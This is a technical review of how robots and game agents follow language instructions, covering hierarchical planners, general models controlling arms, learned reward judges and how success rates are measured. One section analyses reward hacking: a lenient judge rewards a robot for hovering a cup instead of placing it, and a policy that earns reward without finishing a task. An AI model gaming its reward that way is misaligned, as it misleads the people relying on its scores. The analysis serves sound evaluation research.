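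In one design, which *ZimaBlue* calls imagine-then-act, the model first generates future video frames, and a second network infers the actions that would produce them. The sentence affects the robot only through the video. If the video wrongly shows a plate going into the sink, the robot will try to move the plate, but someone watching the video could spot the mistake before the arm moves.

DreamZero instead generates video and actions jointly. LingBot-VA, another WAM, alternates between the two in one sequence. According to *ZimaBlue*, many joint models predict video and actions over the same short stretch of time, which is a drawback because predicting a scene and correcting a grip work on different timescales.

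Generating whole frames is also slow because the model has to refine them over many steps. One remedy, described in the tutorial by Zhang and colleagues, is to use the video model's internal features without finishing the frames. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) gives ForeWAM as an example of a model that uses predictions without decoding a video.

*Self-Distilling Future Video Representations for World Action Models* (2026) gives a precise version of this shortcut. The video model receives the current image and the instruction, *c*, and runs a single pass starting from noise. The system then takes an internal vector, *h*, from the model. A separate decoder uses *h* and the robot's joint positions, *q*, to generate the actions as π(a | q, h). Since the decoder does not receive *c* directly, the instruction can only affect the actions through *h*, much as π0.5's expert depends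 on its backbone. The system also produces no finished video for a person to check.

### Planners and controllers

All these agents have to be fast, which limits their size. SIMA 2 uses Flash-Lite rather than the more capable Pro because the games run in real time. A common compromise is to use a large, slow model to choose what to do and a small, fast one to carry it out.

In April 2022, when language models had no way of controlling a robot directly, Google's SayCan used one to plan steps that the robot carried out with skills it had already learned. Understanding Robots gives the example of cleaning up a spill, where the first steps were to get a rag and go to the spill. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes several later systems that changed what the higher-level model passes down. In Code as Policies, the language model writes a program that calls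 the robot's control functions. In Hi Robot, it writes short instructions for a VLA. In Helix, from the company Figure, a slow model passes a vector of numbers instead of words to a controller that runs 200 times per second. Epoch AI, a research organisation, reports that Figure has also connected OpenAI's models to its robots for higher-level decisions.

The SIMA 2 team used Gemini Pro as a planner for its agent. Every *k* steps, Pro takes in the recent video and outputs an instruction for SIMA 2 in ordinary language. It also outputs a summary, which serves as its memory at the next call. The combined agent built a campfire by following a diagram. It also handled orders such as "Go right" from a user who had first said "From now on, do the opposite of what I tell you". SIMA 2 by itself tends to respond to the immediate instruction, so it needs the planner to keep track of the earlier one.

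In that example, the planner's instruction to the controller should contradict the user's latest sentence. If the controller follows its instructions perfectly, whether the robot does what the user wants depends on the planner. Suppose Ana tells a two-level robot, "Put the cup by the sink, and keep it away from my laptop." The planner might send "pick up the cup", "go to the sink" and "put the cup down". The robot could carry out all three correctly and still move the cup over the laptop, because the planner left out Ana's warning. The planner could repeat the warning in each command, but a controller trained on short commands may handle the longer ones badly, as the VLAs tested by Park and colleagues did with How-level instructions.

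Information can also get lost on the way up. If the cup slips between two of Pro's checks, Pro may detect the slip only after the controller has moved on, and a detail Pro leaves out of its summary may be permanently lost.

*Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026), from the data company Toloka, suggests that the interface between model and robot can matter a great deal. It tested OpenAI's general model GPT-6 Astra on a two-armed robot. When Astra had to select from predefined motions described in text, it succeeded 25% of the time on a simple test. When it controlled the movement itself using camera images, it succeeded 90% of the time on a harder one. Toloka is a vendor testing its own set-ups, and the tasks differed, so the size of the gap shouldn't be taken too seriously. It is still plausible that direct control works better, since a short list of motions may not contain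 the right one.

### General models at the controls

Until recently, there was little reason to let a general model control a robot's movements directly. In July 2026, Anthropic tested several such models on LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated arm tasks. Understanding Robots reports that the best, Claude Mythos Preview, succeeded 5.5% of the time, compared with 86% for MolmoAct, a specialised vision-language-action model.

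OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and within weeks people had filmed it painting the Golden Gate Bridge with a cheap robot arm and slicing cucumbers. Robocurve, an independent evaluator, measured a 95% success rate when it put a block into a bowl, against 5% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. 虎嗅网's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 19 out of 20 attempts at this task, but only 2 out of 20 at fitting a round puzzle piece into its slot.

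Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested Astra more systematically on RoboDojo, a simulated benchmark with 42 tasks. Astra had not been fine-tuned for these tasks. At each turn, it received the instruction, three camera images, the robot's state and a text history, then either chose a target position, angle or opening for the grippers or gave up. Ordinary software, not a trained robot policy, worked out the joint movements needed to reach each target.

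Astra succeeded in 22.48% of 2,100 trials, more than any of the 40 specialised policies on the public leaderboard, the best of which reached 19.34%. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Astra's prompt described each task and its scoring stages, and the other policies didn't get this information. But GPT-5.5 did get it and scored 0.88%, so the prompt alone doesn't explain Astra's result.

The average also combines very different results across tasks. Astra sorted objects according to a spoken-style description in 30% of trials, while no specialised policy exceeded 0.7%. At building a tower, Astra succeeded in 2% of trials and the best specialised policy in 78.7%. Zhang, Wang and colleagues saw Astra lift to the wrong height, approach at the wrong angle or correct itself too late in episodes where it seemed to have understood the task.

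On easier tasks, general models do better. unwire.hk's *OpenAI 解散機械人團隊 GPT-6 Astra 模擬成功率 74.8% 勝專用模型 51%* (2026) reports a simulated test by Nvidia in which Astra succeeded 66.3% of the time when it controlled the robot directly and 74.8% when it worked within a continuous session of OpenAI's coding tool Codex, compared with 28.0% for π0.5. OpenAI has since dissolved its robotics group and moved the researchers into its main research team, on the grounds that general models can be applied to robots directly.

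The obvious obstacle to direct control is speed. In Nvidia's test, Astra took about 18.56 seconds per decision under direct control, compared with milliseconds for π0.5. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026) measured an average of 7.82 minutes per task on one simulated benchmark and 28.43 minutes on RoboDojo, and some tasks on real robots took about 20 minutes. Such delays may be tolerable when the robot is moving a block on a table, but they are too long for it to respond to a cup that has started to tip.

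Simulations can make the delay look less serious because they can pause while the model computes its response. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (Galbot Team, 2026), Astra directed a simulated walking robot for 30 simulated seconds, which took 250 model calls averaging 39.86 seconds each, or nearly three hours. Even with the pauses, none of the five attempts reached the goal. According to 虎嗅网, when someone tried to have Astra control a four-legged robot directly at 50 commands per second, it lasted five seconds.

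Better software can recover some of the lost time. *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* (Laurente-Ticong, November) describes a Robocurve experiment in which Astra had to stand three bottles upright. When the researchers let it adjust the robot's speed and send several commands at once, the median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4, and successes rose from 5 to 10 out of 10. But the robot then carries out several movements before the model looks again.

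*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) recommends leaving precise motion to robot controllers, which again splits control into two levels. The Galbot Team tried one version on ten RoboDojo tasks. π0.5 proposed movements, and Astra either approved them or substituted its own. Together they succeeded in 24 of 50 attempts, compared with 13 for Astra alone. π0.5's proposals were followed in 85.6% of the steps.

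On sorting objects by verbal description, where partial credit counts, the combination scored 38 out of 100, while Astra alone scored 60. π0.5's published results on that task work out to less than 1 out of 100, so Astra was probably correcting bad proposals much of the time. With only five attempts per task, some of the difference could also be chance.

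## Who decides whether an instruction was carried out?

The designers of RoboDojo had to define success for 42 tasks. An agent that learns from reward and accepts any sentence needs a definition of success for every sentence, and someone or something has to apply that definition to every attempt in training. *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward* (Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues, 2018) gives the example "build an L-like shape from red blocks". The L can lie anywhere and point in any direction, and the blue blocks don't matter. A programmer can write a check for that with some effort, but a check that works for any English sentence would need a program that understands English.

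Researchers have used programs, people and learned models to supply the reward.

| Source of reward | Signal | Main cost | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check on the simulator's state | exact success or failure | programming for each kind of instruction | a definition that differs from what people mean |
| On-screen text detection | a message in the game | a rule for each task | blindness to anything the game doesn't announce |
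| Human ratings | a verdict on each video | paid time for every episode | disagreement between raters |
| Classifier trained on fulfilled instructions | probability that a state satisfies the sentence | thousands of examples | reward for states that only resemble success |
| Image–text similarity | match between sentence and recent frames | a large video collection | reward for the right look without the result |
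| Preference feedback | a learned score for progress | up to millions of human marks | neglect of whatever raters overlook |
| Large model as judge | a score or a yes/no answer | a model call for each episode | acceptance of failures |

### Programs and people

In a research simulator, a program can read the position of every object. Commercial games don't report whether a player has carried out an arbitrary instruction. Abi Raad and colleagues therefore used optical character recognition to detect on-screen messages that show a task is complete. For other tasks, they had people judge recorded videos.

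*SIMA 2* tightened the automatic checks. Where possible, the message has to stay on the screen for several seconds, and some tasks limit how many actions the agent may take after finishing. These changes make an agent that opens menus at random less likely to pass by accident. For tasks that need human raters, five people score each video because raters don't always agree.

A program can also apply its definition of success perfectly and still reward the wrong thing. In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team trained some agents in a simulated playroom with scripted rewards for instructions such as "Put object X next to Y". These agents did well on the scripted tests but struggled when people gave the instructions. People phrase the same request in many ways, and they don't all mean the same distance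 by "near".

### Learning from fulfilled instructions

Bahdanau and colleagues replaced the program with a reward model, a network trained on examples to estimate the probability that a state fulfils an instruction. The agent receives a reward of 1 whenever that probability exceeds 0.5. The positive examples are instructions paired with correct final states, and the negative examples are states the agent reaches during training. If the agent finds a state that is wrongly rewarded, that state soon joins the negative examples, and the reward model can learn to reject it.

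A good agent also reaches correct states, and these become negative examples too. The reward model then learns to reject correct states, and the agent gets worse. The remedy was to rank the agent's states by the reward model's score and discard the highest-scoring ones, which are the most likely to be real successes. Keeping only the lowest-scoring 25% as negative examples worked best.

They tested this on a grid with 990 instructions, such as putting a red circle above a blue square. Their agent succeeded 99.5% of the time, compared with 99.9% for an agent trained on the true reward with reward prediction as an extra task. The first agent did just as well on held-out instructions. But it reached only 60% with 8,000 examples, and the best results took more than 100,000. Nobody wrote a reward function for abstract shapes such as the L, so people judged 200 final arrangements. The agent got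 92% right when the grid held four blocks, and 24% when four blocks of another colour were in the way.

Fu, Korattikara and colleagues (2019), in *From Language to Goals*, learned the reward from whole demonstrations by inverse reinforcement learning. This method looks for a reward function under which the demonstrated behaviour would be the best available. In each round, a planner works out the best behaviour under the current reward function r_θ, and the weights θ change by

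Δθ ∝ Σ_{s,a} (ρ_demo(s, a) − ρ_plan(s, a)) · ∇_θ r_θ(o, a, l)

Here ρ measures how often the demonstrator or the planner takes action *a* in state *s*, *o* is what the agent sees in that state, and *l* is the instruction. The reward rises for actions the demonstrator takes in a state more often than the planner, and falls for those the planner takes more often.

The tasks were to "go to X" or "move X to Y" in simulated houses. In new houses, planning with the learned reward succeeded 36.4% of the time, compared with 8.5% for a policy trained to copy the best actions. A fruit bowl looks much the same in any house, but the route to it differs, so a reward for reaching the bowl carries over better than the movements do. The 36.4% depended on a planner with full knowledge of each house, and success was only 8.0% when an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm replaced the planner.

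On "move X to Y", the agent often received the learned reward for arriving at Y without putting the object down. This mistake is easy to learn from demonstrations, because every successful demonstrator is at Y, still holding the object, just before letting go.

### Similarity scores and human preferences

Examples are easier to collect from videos in which people talk about what they are doing. *MineDojo* (2022) introduced MineCLIP, a model trained on 640,000 narrated clips of the game Minecraft to match text with video. The agent's reward is the similarity MineCLIP computes between the instruction and the agent's last 16 frames.

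*MineDojo* compared the MineCLIP reward with hand-written rewards on eight tasks that had a programmed check. Agents trained with MineCLIP succeeded at hunting a cow in 83.5% of attempts, against 48.3% with the hand-written reward, but at shearing a sheep in only 12.1%, against 52.3%. *MineDojo* calls the two rewards comparable because a statistical test found no significant difference across the eight tasks. With gaps this large in both directions, the average is a poor guide to how well the reward will work for a particular instruction. The MineCLIP agents also received a bonus when the programmed check confirmed success.

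For four tasks with no built-in success check, such as laying a carpet, MineCLIP provided the only reward and was also used to judge the final results. Its judgements had matched people's almost perfectly on 200 videos per task, but an agent trained to raise its score may find behaviour that no such test set contains.

According to *MARVL* (2026), some researchers add the similarity score to the task reward, giving r_task + ρ·r_VLM, where ρ sets the weight of the similarity score. The true task reward limits the damage from bad similarity scores, but somebody still has to write the check that a learned reward was supposed to replace.

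The Interactive Agents Team had human raters watch recordings from the playroom and mark the moments when the agent made obvious progress towards what it had been asked to do, or made an obvious mistake. Marking these moments is easier than defining success. Raters averaged 14 marks per five-minute episode and made about 5.1 million in all. The team had considered asking them which of two episodes was better, but free-form conversations about different tasks are hard to compare.

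From these marks a network learned a utility *U* for each moment, with the probability that a later moment t′ is better than an earlier one *t* given by

P(t′ better than t) = σ(U(t′) − U(t)),

where σ is the sigmoid function. The agent's reward at each step is the change in *U*. Over a whole episode these changes add up to U(end) − U(start), so an agent can't profit from picking up a cup and dropping it again and again, provided *U* falls with each drop. The team also created false examples, some of which paired a recording with the instruction from another one. The reward model therefore had to learn that competent behaviour earns nothing if it answers a different request.

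### Reinforcement learning in SIMA 2

SIMA 2's training used first programmed checks and later a large model as judge. After the imitation stage, the team trained the agent on tasks that each combined a saved game state, an instruction and a verification function. Paid participants entered random game states, explored, and suggested several tasks that a player could complete from there. The team found more tasks by running the verification functions over human recordings and pairing each completed task with a nearby saved state. They then removed tasks that people couldn't finish within the time limit. Some tasks had extra rewards meant to improve instruction following.

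Having several tasks for the same state should make the agent use the instruction, as in the rooms with a red ball and a blue ball. Tasks taken from recordings may encourage this less, because the saved state comes from shortly before a player did what the instruction asks for.

The team then had SIMA 2 improve itself in ASKA, a Viking survival game kept out of its earlier training. One Gemini model proposed tasks that looked achievable from the current state. SIMA 2 attempted them, and another Gemini model scored the video of each attempt from 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as success. The rubric covered both completion and directness, so unnecessary actions lowered the score. SIMA 2 trained on its scored attempts and then produced new ones.

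The team calibrated the rubric by adjusting the prompt until the scores agreed with human preferences between pairs of attempts in a small dataset. A preference only determines which of two scores should be higher. If people preferred attempt A to attempt B, scores of 30 and 20 match that preference as well as 90 and 60 do. The calibration therefore gives some reason to trust the ranking, but much less reason to think that people would start calling a task done at a score of 50.

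The team first used a fixed set of tasks such as "Gather the berries", "Extinguish the campfire" and "Open the workshop hut menu". SIMA 2 initially scored above 50 on fewer than a quarter of them. Its average score rose steadily over successive rounds and eventually passed that of people with hours of experience in the game. By the end, it scored above 50 on every task.

These curves come from the same Gemini-based reward model that supplied the training signal, so they would look much the same if the agent had partly learned to do whatever raises the score. The comparison with people is also doubtful because the rubric penalises detours, so a human player could complete every task and still lose points.

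A second experiment gave more independent evidence. The Gemini task setter chose what the agent practised, concentrating on skills with low scores, such as using ASKA's unfamiliar crafting menu. People then instructed the trained agent by hand as it worked through the game's technology tree. It got much further than the original SIMA 2 and built a shelter within an hour. A lenient judge can't explain that result, because the game's rules determine whether a player can build a shelter. But this was only a demonstration, and a lenient judge could still have affected the practice, since the task setter would have been less likely to repeat a skill that Gemini had wrongly passed.

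The method also raised SIMA 2's scores, which Gemini again assigned, in photorealistic worlds generated by another model, Genie 3. After practice in urban scenes, SIMA 2 improved on nearly all the training tasks, often by 25 points or more, and on most of the test tasks, which were set in natural landscapes.

### What a wrong judge teaches

Suppose Ana's robot is learning to put a cup in the sink and succeeds in 5% of its attempts. The judge accepts 90% of successes and 10% of failures. Out of 1,000 attempts, 50 succeed and the judge accepts 45 of them. The other 950 fail and the judge accepts 95 of them. So 95 of the 140 rewarded attempts, about 68%, are failures, and training makes the robot more likely to repeat them.

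How much harm this does depends on which failures the judge accepts. If it picks them at random, the average reward at a success rate *p* is

0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.8p

This still rises with *p*, so the robot gains by succeeding more often, although it learns more slowly than with a perfect judge. Imitating the accepted attempts would also work. Of these, 32% are successes, compared with 5% of all attempts, and if the robot reproduced that mixture, 81% of the attempts accepted in the next round would be successes.

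Now suppose that in all 95 accepted failures the robot holds the cup over the sink and never lets go, and that the judge accepts this every time. Hovering then earns an average reward of 1.0, while putting the cup in the sink earns 0.9. A robot that maximises reward will learn to hover, and its true success rate will fall to zero as its score rises to 100%. Fu and colleagues found this kind of mistake in their learned rewards.

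*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) reports such a failure on a simulated robot task called Assemble-Nut. A pretrained vision-language model judged from the images and the instruction whether the robot had finished, and it often marked the task complete too early. A policy trained only on these judgments collected high rewards without ever completing the task. Bahdanau and colleagues also saw many false positives early in training, but suspected that these errors helped by giving the agent some reward before it could finish anything. Their reward model kept learning from the agent's mistakes, however, while a fixed model keeps rewarding the same mistakes.

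One defence is to make the judge stricter. *VLAW* (2026), which trains a robot policy and a world model together, found that a vision-language model answering yes or no accepted too many failures. The researchers then counted an attempt as successful only if the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8, and false positives fell substantially. A stricter judge usually rejects more real successes too, but that can be worth it when successes are rare. If Ana's judge accepted only 60% of successes and 1% of failures, failures would make up 24% of the rewarded attempts instead of 68%. A higher threshold wouldn't help with hovering if the judge gave hovering a high probability of being a success.

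The judge's errors also matter less when the robot is more capable. If the robot succeeded in 50% of its attempts, only 10% of the attempts rewarded by the original judge would be failures. This is another reason to begin with imitation.

Whatever judges the agent's success must also interpret the instruction. *RoboJev* (2026), which presents an open model for judging robot success, cites a benchmark of "paraphrase fragility", which means that a reward model scores the same trajectory differently when someone rewords the task.

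### Learned judges on real robots

*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 vision-language models as judges of robot videos. Each model was given an instruction and a video, and scored the robot from 1, for no progress, to 5, for perfect completion. Across 2,831 episodes with human-verified scores, GPT-5 mini was off by 0.69 points on average, GPT-5 by 0.81, and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google had trained for robotics, by 0.91. An error of one point can matter, because a 4 means the robot missed a minor requirement. These models are from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

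Lee and colleagues' own judge, RoboReward 8B, had the lowest average error, at 0.67. Most robot recordings show successes, so a judge trained on them could learn to give every video a 5 regardless of the instruction. To prevent this, the researchers added training examples that pair the same videos with different instructions. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot gets partial credit for "place pepper in the shelf" and none for "clean the pot on the stove". They also cut some videos short to show unfinished tasks. When they left out both kinds of example, the average error of a smaller version of the judge rose from 0.85 to 1.45.

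They then used the judges to train a real robot arm by reinforcement learning, starting from a policy trained by imitation. The table gives success over 20 trials.

| Source of reward | Put the toy monkey on the towel | Open the drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 5% | 10% |
| Human | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

Gemini's average error was only about a quarter of a point larger than RoboReward's, but using Gemini as the judge produced almost no learning on the monkey task. The exact sizes of these gaps are uncertain because there were only two tasks with 20 trials each. In simulation, where the researchers could test more judges, a judge's accuracy also correlated strongly with the success of the trained policy (r = 0.83).

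Because attempts on a real robot are slow, other teams train inside a learned model of the world. In *VLA-RFT* (2025), a VLA receives an initial image and an instruction and generates several sequences of actions. The world model predicts the result of each sequence and supplies a reward for fine-tuning the VLA. *NORA-1.5* (2025) also uses predicted future states to score a VLA's actions. Relying on predictions adds another source of error, because the world model may predict a firm grip where a real cup would slip, and then even a perfect judge would reward the wrong movement.

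### Instruction following or dexterity?

A higher success rate after reinforcement learning could mean that the agent makes better use of the instruction, or just that it moves better. Lee and colleagues' robot results can't distinguish the two, because they trained and tested the arm on the same task. A policy that opened the drawer regardless of the instruction could also have scored 80%. They would have needed to test the trained robot with counterfactual instructions to tell the difference.

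SIMA 2's training tasks are better suited to teaching instruction following, but the team published a before-and-after comparison of the reinforcement stage only for language and reasoning, not for embodied performance. After that stage, the losses left by the imitation stage had grown to 8.4% on the coding benchmark and 19.5% on the science benchmark, but had shrunk to 15.4% on mathematics.

The best evidence that reinforcement learning improves more than dexterity comes from the playroom, where the Interactive Agents Team compared agents with and without the reinforcement stage. On "Put object X next to Y", where imitation had stopped producing gains, reinforcement learning roughly doubled the success rate. The objects varied, so an agent that ignored the words would usually have failed, although better grasping could account for some of the increase. The agents also got better at answering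 questions about the colour, number and presence of objects, a task that requires looking around but little skill at handling things. When people gave the instructions and judged the results, the agents reached about 92% of the human success rate. The team didn't test whether reinforcement learning made the agents follow counterfactual instructions more reliably.

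## How often do agents carry out what they are told?

Developers judge finished agents much as they judge attempts in training. They give the agent a list of instructions, start each attempt from a saved state or a newly arranged table, and report the share of attempts that pass. That share depends on the agent's ability, but also on which instructions the developers choose, how strictly they check each attempt and how much time they allow.

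### SIMA 2 against human players

When DeepMind announced SIMA 2 in November 2025, it compared the agent with SIMA 1 and with people. SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind’s SIMA 2 agent learns to think and act* (2025) gives overall success rates of 65% for SIMA 2, 31% for SIMA 1 and 71% for people. The tests used worlds that SIMA 2 had trained in. Each began from a saved state that was not in the training data, but the maps, menus and items were familiar.

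SiliconANGLE doesn't break down the 65% figure by how tasks were judged. *SIMA 2* reports that the agent roughly doubled SIMA 1's success rate both on tasks judged by people and on tasks checked by a program. This agreement makes the improvement more credible, because the two methods go wrong in different ways.

The team also sorted the tasks by skill. SIMA 2 did nearly as well as people at interaction, such as using a workbench, and at managing objects, such as picking up a tool or buying a chair. It was further behind in gathering resources and in combat, which includes hunting. To hunt a deer in the game *Valheim*, a player usually has to crouch, approach from downwind and strike quickly, then chase the deer if it bolts. "Hunt a deer" is easy to understand, so many of these failures probably come from execution.

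The human players knew the games well, but they faced the same time limits as the agents, and some tasks allowed only three seconds. People often ran out of time because they weren't paying attention at the start, the system lagged or they fumbled the controls. The team therefore also measured how often people succeeded without a time limit, and in combat that rate was substantially higher. SiliconANGLE doesn't specify whether the 71% was measured with or without the limit.

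### A harder test than in 2024

SIMA 1's 31% partly reflects a change in the test. In the original evaluation, described in *One Agent, Many Environments*, judges assessed SIMA 1 on nearly 1,500 instructions. It completed 40% of the tasks in *Goat Simulator 3* and 34% in *No Man's Sky*, where the players whose recordings were used to train it completed 60%. According to DeepMind's announcement of *SIMA 2*, SIMA 1's newer score comes from a much more difficult set of tasks with more complex instructions, so it can't be compared directly with the earlier scores.

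Some of the added difficulty comes from the stricter automatic checks. Success must persist, and on some tasks the agent must also stop once it has finished. Stopping is some evidence that the agent recognises the task as complete. It is also useful, because an agent that carries on may undo its work or wander off before the next instruction arrives.

The team also added many more chained tasks. The program sends each instruction once the agent has completed the previous one, and an attempt succeeds only if the agent completes every step. These tasks test whether an agent can carry out several instructions in a row, but not whether it can remember a list. The human players, by contrast, saw all the steps at the start.

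### Unfamiliar worlds

The team tested SIMA 1 and SIMA 2 in two games that neither had trained on. In Minecraft, they used 50 types of task from the MineDojo benchmark, with 15 starting configurations each. SIMA 2 completed 26 of the 50 types and SIMA 1 completed two (harvesting dirt and fighting a spider). In ASKA, the other game, SIMA 1 could do little more than open the map or pick up an object right beside it.

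An agent that completes 26 of 50 types can have a success rate far below 52%. If one success is enough for a type to count, the agent could reach 26 types with as few as 26 successes in 750 attempts, or 3.5%. SIMA 2's success rate was higher than that, since it was more than 10 percentage points above SIMA 1's in both games. Minecraft was also partly familiar to SIMA 2, because Gemini could draw on knowledge from the large amount of material about the game online. ASKA only became available to players in June 2024, so it is the better test of how SIMA 2 handles an unfamiliar world.

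For comparison, the team recruited people who had played video games but never these two, and gave them written instructions on the controls. The team counted only first attempts, because people learn the basics within two or three tasks. These beginners succeeded at roughly 19% of a sample of 16 MineDojo tasks and 32% of a sample of 25 ASKA tasks. The team suggests that SIMA 2's initial performance is approaching that of a person playing these games for the first time.

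The team also cautions against drawing strong conclusions from direct comparisons with people, because people tended to run out of time, while agents tended to search in the wrong places. A beginner who runs out of time may well succeed ten minutes later. SIMA 2 improved at ASKA through further rounds of training on its own attempts.

### Robots on real tables

Physical tests are slower because someone has to set the scene up again after every attempt. Results from one laboratory may also depend on its camera, lighting and table. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and Lee, 2025) therefore spread the work over evaluators at seven academic institutions, who used the same type of robot but no fixed set of tasks or surroundings. The evaluators compared seven policies in pairs over more than 600 episodes. The researchers found that these comparisons ranked the policies more accurately than conventional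 centralised testing.

Users can't tell from a ranking of policies how often a robot will do as told. A policy that succeeds on 20% of instructions should rank above one that succeeds on 10%, but it would still fail on four in five.

*RoboDojo* (2026) includes 18 real-world tasks as well as the simulated ones, on which GPT-6 Astra succeeded 22.48% of the time. The real-world tasks use three models of two-armed robot, so a policy can't do well just by suiting one machine. Physical tests also involve sensor noise, inaccurate motors and awkward contact between objects. Simulators reproduce these poorly, so the simulated success rates are a weak guide to how the same policies would perform on real robots.

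Individual laboratories do publish success rates for physical robots. *Dynin-Robotics* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), from Seoul National University, compares five policies on one robot arm. The researchers trained their own policy on about 1.33 million recorded robot trajectories. They hid part of each recording, such as the actions, the next image or the instruction, and trained the network to fill it in. They then used demonstrations to adapt the policy to the test tasks. They also describe a reinforcement learning stage, but it adjusts only how the network revises its draft actions and leaves the network itself unchanged.

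The arm had to pick up a named fruit and put it in a target place, sort coloured cubes into matching boxes, stack four cubes in any order, and stack them in the colour order given in the instruction. The table shows the percentage of successful attempts.

| Policy | Built on | Named fruit | Sorting | Stacking, any order | Stacking, instructed order | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynin-Robotics | model of text, images and speech | 97.5 | 85.5 | 62.0 | 68.5 | 78.4 |
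| π0.5 | vision-language model | 96.5 | 83.5 | 63.5 | 64.0 | 76.9 |
| Cosmos Policy | video generator | 98.0 | 87.0 | 67.5 | 42.0 | 73.6 |
| GR00T-N1.6 | vision-language model | 91.0 | 78.0 | 59.5 | 63.5 | 73.0 |
| Mimic-Video | video generator | 96.5 | 84.5 | 64.0 | 39.5 | 71.1 |

Dynin-Robotics did best at stacking in the instructed order, but its 4.5-point lead over π0.5 could easily be chance. Every success rate is a multiple of half a percentage point, which is consistent with 200 attempts per task. If there were 200, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −5 to +14 points. The 22-point gap between π0.5 and Cosmos Policy is much too large to be explained by chance. The two policies built on video generators stacked as well as the others when any order was allowed, but their success rates fell by about 25 points when the instruction fixed the order.

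These two policies were probably still using the instruction to some extent. Four cubes have 24 possible orders, so a policy that chose one at random would be right once in 24 attempts if the tests covered all the orders evenly. Choosing at random would have given Cosmos Policy a success rate of about 3%, but its actual rate was 42%.

The other three policies scored slightly higher when the instruction fixed the order. This is odd, because any correctly ordered stack would also have passed the easier test. The difference may be noise, or a fixed order may help by leaving fewer possible choices. The team that developed one of the five policies ran the comparison, using one workspace and training the policies by different methods. The results support the claim that policies of similar dexterity can differ greatly in how well they follow a specified stacking order, but they don't establish which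 policy is best.

### The same average, different reliability

The ranking also depends on which tasks go into the average. Cosmos Policy was the best of the five on three tasks but came third overall because of the fourth, stacking in the instructed order. Without that task, it would have come first with an average of 84.2%, ahead of Dynin-Robotics at 81.7%.

An agent's success can depend as much on the conditions as on the task. Dynin-Robotics succeeded 98.1% of the time on the standard version of the simulated LIBERO benchmark. On LIBERO-Plus, a variant with altered scenes, the same policy averaged 73.0%, with 59.8% when the camera changed and 48.2% when the robot changed. A user whose camera is in an unusual position should expect a success rate closer to the lower figures.

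Even in fixed conditions, an average doesn't reveal whether an instruction that worked once will work again. Suppose Ana gives her robot ten different instructions, and p_i is the chance that it carries out instruction *i* on any one attempt. If attempts are independent, then

- average success = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p₁₀) / 10
- chance that a randomly chosen instruction works *k* times in a row = (p₁^k + p₂^k + … + p₁₀^k) / 10

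Two robots can both average 80% success on the same ten instructions but differ in how consistently they carry out each one. If the first robot succeeds 80% of the time on every instruction, its chance of carrying out the same instruction five times in a row is 33%. If the second always carries out eight of the instructions and never the other two, its chance of doing so for an instruction picked at random is 80%. Ana would probably prefer the second robot, because she could learn which two jobs to do herself.

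If a tester tries each instruction only once, the two robots look alike. To tell them apart, the tester has to try each instruction several times and publish the results for each one separately. The 15 configurations of each MineDojo task type make this possible, although they also change the starting scene.

### Errors in a chain

Small failure rates add up when a job has several steps. The chance of completing all *n* steps is

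P(all) = p₁ · p₂ · … · p_n,

where p_i now stands for the chance of completing step *i* once the earlier steps have succeeded. Five independent steps at 90% each succeed together 59% of the time, and ten steps succeed together 35% of the time. To clear five things off Ana's breakfast table without a failure nine times out of ten, the robot would need to succeed at each one about 98% of the time.

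On a real robot, Dynin-Robotics completed 62% of its cube stacks in any order, which is what we would expect if it had to place three cubes on top of the first and placed each one correctly about 85% of the time. Longer tasks also tend to be harder in simulation. On the standard LIBERO benchmark, π0.5 succeeded on 92.4% of the long tasks and on 98.0% to 98.8% of the tasks in the other three groups.

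The steps of a real task are seldom independent. If each of five steps succeeds 90% of the time overall, the chance of completing all five can be anywhere from 50% to 90%. It is 90% if the steps always fail together, for example because someone knocks the camera out of place one day in ten and nothing works that day. It is 50% if no two steps ever fail on the same occasion.

The success rates in the formula are also hard to measure. Developers usually test a single instruction from a tidy starting point, but the third step of a real job starts from wherever the second one ended. A robot that sets a cup down too close to the edge can pass the test for that step and still make the next movement riskier. On the other hand, a robot that detects a failure can try again. If the job allows the extra time and the first failure broke nothing, one independent second attempt at each step would raise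 a 90% success rate to 99%, and the rate for the five-step chain to 95%.

Chaining tasks also magnifies the uncertainty in small tests. In Robocurve's test, GPT-6 Astra put a block into a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts. That result is consistent with a true success rate from about 76% to 99%, so the chance of succeeding five times in a row could be anywhere from about 25% to 95%.

Some failures on long tasks don't come from mistakes in individual steps. The SIMA team reports that SIMA 2 still struggles with long tasks that require many steps of reasoning and checking whether it has reached the goal. It also has a short memory, because a longer one would slow its responses. An agent that forgets what it has already done gets less reliable as the task goes on, so multiplying its success rates on separate short tasks would overstate its chances of completing the long one.

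### Success without the instruction

All these figures count attempts in which the agent did the right thing, whether or not the instruction caused it. In the sorting task, for instance, the coloured cubes and matching boxes already suggest what to do.

Lee, Kim and colleagues tested whether two models use their instructions by replacing the instruction with a random string of the same length in two simulated tasks. With the random string, π0.5 still picked out the right fruit 34% of the time, down from 64%, and inserted a flower 16% of the time, down from 32%, so the instruction clearly helped. Mimic-Video's success rose from 8% to 10% on the fruit task and from 18% to 28% on the flower task, so there is no sign that it benefited from the instruction on either.

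A random string is an imperfect test because it may disrupt a policy's movements just by being unlike anything in training. A counterfactual instruction avoids this problem because it is an ordinary, feasible request.

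## Do agents follow the instruction or the scene?

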